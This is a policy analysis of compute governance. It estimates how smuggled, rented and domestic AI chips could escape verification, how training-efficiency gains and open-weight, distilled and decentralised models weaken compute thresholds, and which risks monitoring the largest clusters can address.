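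The physical reasons for a threshold near 10 megawatts are more convincing than the test. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers but can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building looks unusual. A facility with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

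Converting megawatts to chips is approximate. Ten megawatts supports at most about 8,000 H100s, based on Sastry and colleagues' power figures. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so a site below the threshold can hold more H100e each year.

Finding a large power user doesn't establish that it runs AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves some out. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use hundreds of megawatts and draw power about as steadily as data centres do. Utility records could help investigators narrow the list, but a foreign government might not share them. Millions of businesses each use about as much power as a 100-kilowatt data centre.

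All these figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Smuggled chips may not be in large facilities. One vendor told the New York Times that companies bought 200 to 300 chips from him at a time. If all 660,000 smuggled H100e were in clusters of 300, there would be 2,200 clusters, each far too small for satellites to distinguish from an ordinary business.

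### Serial numbers and loan documents

Investigators can sometimes find chips through records made for other purposes. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes how Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a server rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The rack was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The lender's filing gave the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in a public warranty database. The database showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack, and that the model matched a rack with 72 of the restricted Blackwell chips.

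Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. It later traced the serial numbers of the servers found in Shanghai to shipments it sent in late 2025 to a customer in Malaysia, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*, citing Reuters. Gigabyte says it does not know how the equipment reached China. Shuoyao is a Megaspeed service provider, but Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware to the site, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*.

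Bloomberg's tracing depended on a serial number. Another company disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same data centre, but its documents gave no serial numbers, so Bloomberg could not trace them in the same way. The filings also cover only equipment that companies pledged for loans, so a buyer who paid cash for the same rack might have left no public record.

Wider searches of public records have found only a tiny part of the estimated total. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of procurement records from Chinese universities and research institutes. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that traders diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the Super Micro price, Epoch's median of 660,000 H100e would have cost almost $12 billion, nearly 900 times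 the value of those shipments. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. Such searches are much better for finding routes and buyers than for estimating a total.

### Rented, smuggled and domestic chips

The smuggling estimates don't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. The chips would never have entered China, and US rules generally permitted such access before the remote-access rule of November 2026.

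The amounts can be large. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* reports on a Reuters investigation of 110 Megaspeed documents from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion, linked to the Alibaba subsidiary Apex, for 615 computing systems. That is about $3.4 million each, a plausible price for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were such racks, they would contain about 44,000 GPUs, or 100,000 H100e. The documents do not show that Chinese companies used the chips remotely or that anyone shipped them to China illegally, and Alibaba disputes the accusations about its subsidiary.

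Rented capacity could exceed smuggled capacity, judging by a Jefferies forecast of the sales Nvidia might lose in a year because of the remote-access rule. At the Super Micro price, those sales would come to about 2.5 to 3.5 million H100e. But the conversion is rough, and a forecast of lost sales isn't a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent now.

Adding up the rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips would not give a reliable total for risky compute, partly because some chips could be counted twice. If Megaspeed's missing GPUs are still in Malaysia, they may be part of the capacity it planned to rent to Chinese customers, but if they are in Shanghai, they are smuggled. An analyst who added all of Megaspeed's contracts to Epoch's estimate could count the same GPUs as both rented and smuggled. A rented chip also already appears in the total of the cloud company that owns it.

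The chips also raise different concerns. A smuggled chip is evidence that a barred party is using it, but its owner may do nothing dangerous with it. The buyer in the $120 million order, for example, was a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. But C4ADS found that most of the universities and institutes in its procurement records had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. A Chinese company that runs Huawei chips at home may not be breaking any rule, and the Nvidia chips it rents abroad may be governed.

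Suppose a Chinese developer rents 100,000 H100e from an enrolled neocloud in Malaysia, owns 50,000 H100e of Huawei chips in a well-known data centre, and has 20,000 H100e of smuggled Nvidia chips at an undiscovered site. Its total of 170,000 H100e is useful for judging how well it can compete, but only the smuggled 20,000 H100e is hidden capacity. If the developer runs chatbots on the Huawei and smuggled chips and trains an undeclared model on the rented ones, all of its undeclared training takes place on governed chips.

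## What can be done with compute outside the largest clusters

An undiscovered site with 10,000 or 20,000 H100e would be tiny compared with the leading developers' clusters, but it could still train a fairly capable model. Some harmful uses of AI don't require a large training run. A verifier that received reports only from the largest clusters could therefore miss risky computing elsewhere.

### Ten thousand chips for ninety days

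Suppose a developer trains one model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that:

10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

Sastry and colleagues assume a rate of 30 per cent, which would give a total of about 2.3 × 10²⁵. The next table uses the 40 per cent rate and Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train three well-known models.

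| | Operations | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 months |
| Californian threshold | 10²⁶ | 10 months |
| Grok 4, from xAI (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years |

Epoch calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Even so, the cluster could clearly exceed the European threshold and match GPT-4's training compute within 90 days, but it could not come close to Grok 4's.

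Training for much longer would be a poor way to catch up, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. Rahman calculates that, at current rates of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months is not worthwhile. In that time, 10,000 H100s could perform just under 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

Such a cluster would cost about $500 million at the prices Rahman uses, so most criminals could not afford one, but a large company or a government could. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of chips have been smuggled into China, which would be enough for 66 such clusters.

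### What a count of operations leaves out

Meta did a training run of about this size for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty chips or memory. At the same rate per chip, a run on 10,000 chips would be interrupted about 430 times in 90 days, or about once every five hours. The developer would need engineers who could restart the run each time without losing much work.

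The calculation also covers only the final, successful run. If experiments and failed attempts used as much computing as that run, the project would take six months instead of three. The developer needs good data too. Rahman notes that a run of 10²⁶ operations could require tens of trillions of different tokens (short pieces of text), more than anyone has collected from the open web.

These difficulties make 3 × 10²⁵ operations less useful to a newcomer than to Meta. Newer methods make them more useful, since a developer who starts today doesn't have to train a model the way OpenAI trained GPT-4. Epoch combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 scores 126. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148, although Epoch estimates that training it took little more than a quarter as many operations as training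 GPT-4. The 10,000 H100s could perform that many in 17 days.

### Why the same capability needs less compute each year

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls even if chips stay the same, because researchers keep finding more efficient model designs and training procedures and have become better at selecting data.

The rate at which training becomes more efficient is uncertain. Rahman uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the efficiency of pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) triples each year. For a world in which a treaty restricts AI research, he assumes growth of only 50 per cent a year. Some pairs of models suggest a much faster rate. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores higher on Epoch's index than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, with about an eighth of the estimated training compute. That would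 be a gain of more than tenfold a year. But a single pair is weak evidence, because the compute estimates are rough and the developer of the later model may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones.

The next table shows what each rate would do over three years to a capability that now takes 10²⁵ operations.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
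|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 3,250 |
| 1.5 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 960 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 120 |
| 10 times | 10²² | 3 |

If training efficiency triples each year, a developer would need 27 times less compute after three years to train an equally capable model. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still cover the largest runs, but it would miss new models as capable as those it was written to cover. Lawmakers could lower the threshold 27-fold, but the law would then regulate many more developers, most of them harmless. Regulators would also have to find much smaller clusters, and a cluster of 120 H100s is far too small for satellites to detect.

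Rahman estimates that chips also deliver 37 per cent more computing per dollar each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this would make the same capability almost 70 times cheaper in three years.

Proposals for international agreements differ widely on how large a training run they would allow. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would prohibit training runs above a fixed size: 10²⁴ operations in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. A developer with 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest limit in three days and the highest in eight years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, the search for hidden clusters will fail before other kinds of enforcement do, because small clusters look like ordinary businesses.

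Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms have weakened chips as a chokepoint, and gives DeepSeek as an example. This is persuasive if the aim of controls is to deny a rival a particular capability permanently, but less so if the aim is to preserve a lead, because the developer with the largest cluster can use the same methods on many more chips. Chatham House still recommends compute thresholds, alongside controls on who can use the most powerful models.

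### Adapting an open-weight model

A person who wants to misuse AI can often start from a model that someone else has trained. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it. Users can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. A developer can build safeguards into an open-weight model, but can't recall the model or stop users from altering their copies.

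Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original training. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was first trained on 1.1 trillion tokens of mostly general text, then fine-tuned into a chat assistant on another 14.8 billion, about 1.3 per cent as many. The fine-tuning took roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations, which 100 H100s could perform in about two days. Teaching a model an unfamiliar skill may take more, but even a much larger job would use a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier training run.

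The harm that someone can do this way depends on how good open-weight models are. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January, slightly further than in October 2025. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later finding that the lag in cyber capabilities is six to seven months. In October 2026, the leading open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

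The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch's general figure would give a lag of nearly eight months. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may worsen the models' performance and so exaggerate the gap. A lag of four to eight months is short given that an open-weight model remains available indefinitely.

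Several of the best open-weight models of late 2025 and early 2026 also fall below the training compute thresholds in current law. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations each, about half of the European threshold of 10²⁵. A verifier who looked only for runs above that threshold would have missed all three.

Some capable models do not need AI chips made for data centres. Epoch reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. No governed-chip system described so far covers those cards.

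### Copying a stronger model's outputs

A developer can also improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the expensive training, so the weaker model's developer needs only access to the answers, usually through a paid service, and enough chips for a comparatively small training run.

Chip telemetry is poorly suited to detecting when someone copies a stronger model by asking it questions. Even if the stronger model runs on a fully monitored frontier cluster, the copier's questions add only a little to its ordinary load. The company that sells access to the model has better evidence because it can see which customers ask unusually many questions and what they ask. Chatham House recommends controlling which queries people can run, at what scale, and who can run them. These controls don't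 work for an open-weight model, because the copier can run it privately.

Distillation depends on someone else producing a better model first. It can therefore shorten a weaker developer's lag considerably, but it is much less likely to put that developer ahead.

### Running many copies

The amount of compute matters more if someone wants a model to do a lot of work. If each running copy of a frontier model needs 30 chips, 300 chips could run 10 copies, while a cluster of 10,000 could run about 330. Since agents can share a copy, the larger cluster might support thousands of agents.

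An attacker with a few agents may be able to break into one company, but would need many more to attack thousands of companies in the same week. A government that wanted AI to do most of its weapons research might need even more. Small operations could run almost anywhere, while large ones would use enough chips for a verifier to notice the cluster. The readings from that cluster would still look like those of any busy chatbot service.

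### Training spread over several sites

A developer without a large cluster might train a model across several smaller ones. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, over connections far faster than the internet. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The sites exchange much less data this way, but their copies drift apart between exchanges, so each operation improves the model less.

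*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a very large company linking its own data centres from volunteers pooling their machines over the internet. Training by a company across its own sites hardly weakens the case for watching frontier clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each of them enormous. A regulator would only have to count linked sites together, and Epoch expects companies to build larger single sites first.

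Training over the internet could matter more to a verifier, because the machines can be small and belong to many people. Developers have completed several public runs.

| Model | Parameters | Operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 groups at a time, each with at least 8 B200s |
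| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released nearly three years earlier, in 2023. Training it took about a thousandth of the computing that Epoch estimates for Grok 4. Pluralis-8B is much smaller, but Avraham and colleagues kept it training for 40 days while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. They report that the run was 63 per cent as efficient as a conventional run on H100s.

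Google researchers have had good results with more powerful hardware. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that loosely linked groups of chips could produce models about as good as those from standard training. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, and the researchers simulated failures in systems of up to 2.4 million. They aimed to keep large training runs going when chips fail, so commercial developers have their own reasons to improve these methods.

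The extra computing needed to split a training run could grow quickly with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), splitting a run among eight groups of chips has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 groups suggests the run would need six times as many operations. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as in a single cluster. Both estimates extend results from small experiments to much larger runs, so the true figures could be considerably higher or lower.

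Epoch found that the computing used in internet-based training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet-based training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. Matching GPT-4's training compute is more realistic, since Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

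Public projects are growing because they can recruit strangers, which a secret project can't easily do. A secret project would have to obtain its own chips, and more of them than a single cluster would need. Rahman therefore thinks a chip registry, along with whistleblower programmes and inspections, would be especially effective against spread-out training.

So far, large developers have had little reason to accept the extra cost of spreading training across many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that large runs will stay in a few big data centres as long as frontier training is legal, but that a ban would push violators towards many smaller sites. A verifier therefore can't infer from the rarity of spread-out training today that it would stay rare under a strict agreement.

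### How much warning the largest clusters give

Supporters of monitoring the largest clusters can still point out that new capabilities tend to appear there first. On Epoch's figures, if a frontier model showed a new ability to attack computer systems in January, an open-weight model would probably match it by July or August. In the meantime, governments and software companies could look for the weaknesses the model exploits and fix the most dangerous ones. They would have longer if an outside evaluator tested the model before its release.

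This warning depends on someone testing the frontier models for the capability, because telemetry would not reveal it. The lag is also an average, so open-weight developers might match one skill in two months and another in a year. A company with a stolen copy of a frontier model would have no lag.

Six months may also be too short for some defences. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Publishing a fix can therefore alert attackers to the weakness, so software companies have to get fixes to users faster than before. Months of warning would help a company only if it used them to speed up its updates.

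### Risks that need large clusters and risks that do not

Whether complete reports from the largest clusters are enough depends on how much computing a given harm requires.

| Risk | Computing needed | Value of complete reports from the largest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| One developer or country gains a large lead in capability | About 160,000 H100s to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days, and more for later models | High, because the lead would be hard to gain anywhere else |
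| Someone secretly trains a model a year or so behind the frontier | About 10,000 H100s or fewer for a few months | Some warning of what the model might do, but no sign of the run |
| Someone misuses a model that is already public | From one consumer GPU to a few hundred AI chips | Almost none once the model is available |

The case for watching only the largest clusters is strong for the first of these risks. A government worried that a rival will pull far ahead can concentrate on the few sites where this could happen. Better algorithms do little to change this, since whoever has the most chips can use them too. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would have a hundredth of the capacity of a developer with a million. If its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would still need more than four years to match what that developer can do now, and the developer would have advanced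 in the meantime.

Even data from every AI chip in the world would help little against the misuse of public models, because a criminal using an open-weight model on eight rented GPUs would look much like a small business using the same model to answer customers' emails. Governments would have to rely more on secure software, ordinary police work and checks by the companies that rent out the chips.

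A capability can move from the first group of risks to the last within a year. When only one developer can use AI to find serious weaknesses in software, reports from its clusters and tests of its models cover most of the danger. Once an open-weight model can do it, those reports cover only a small part of the danger, even if the developer's clusters are just as large and the reports just as accurate.
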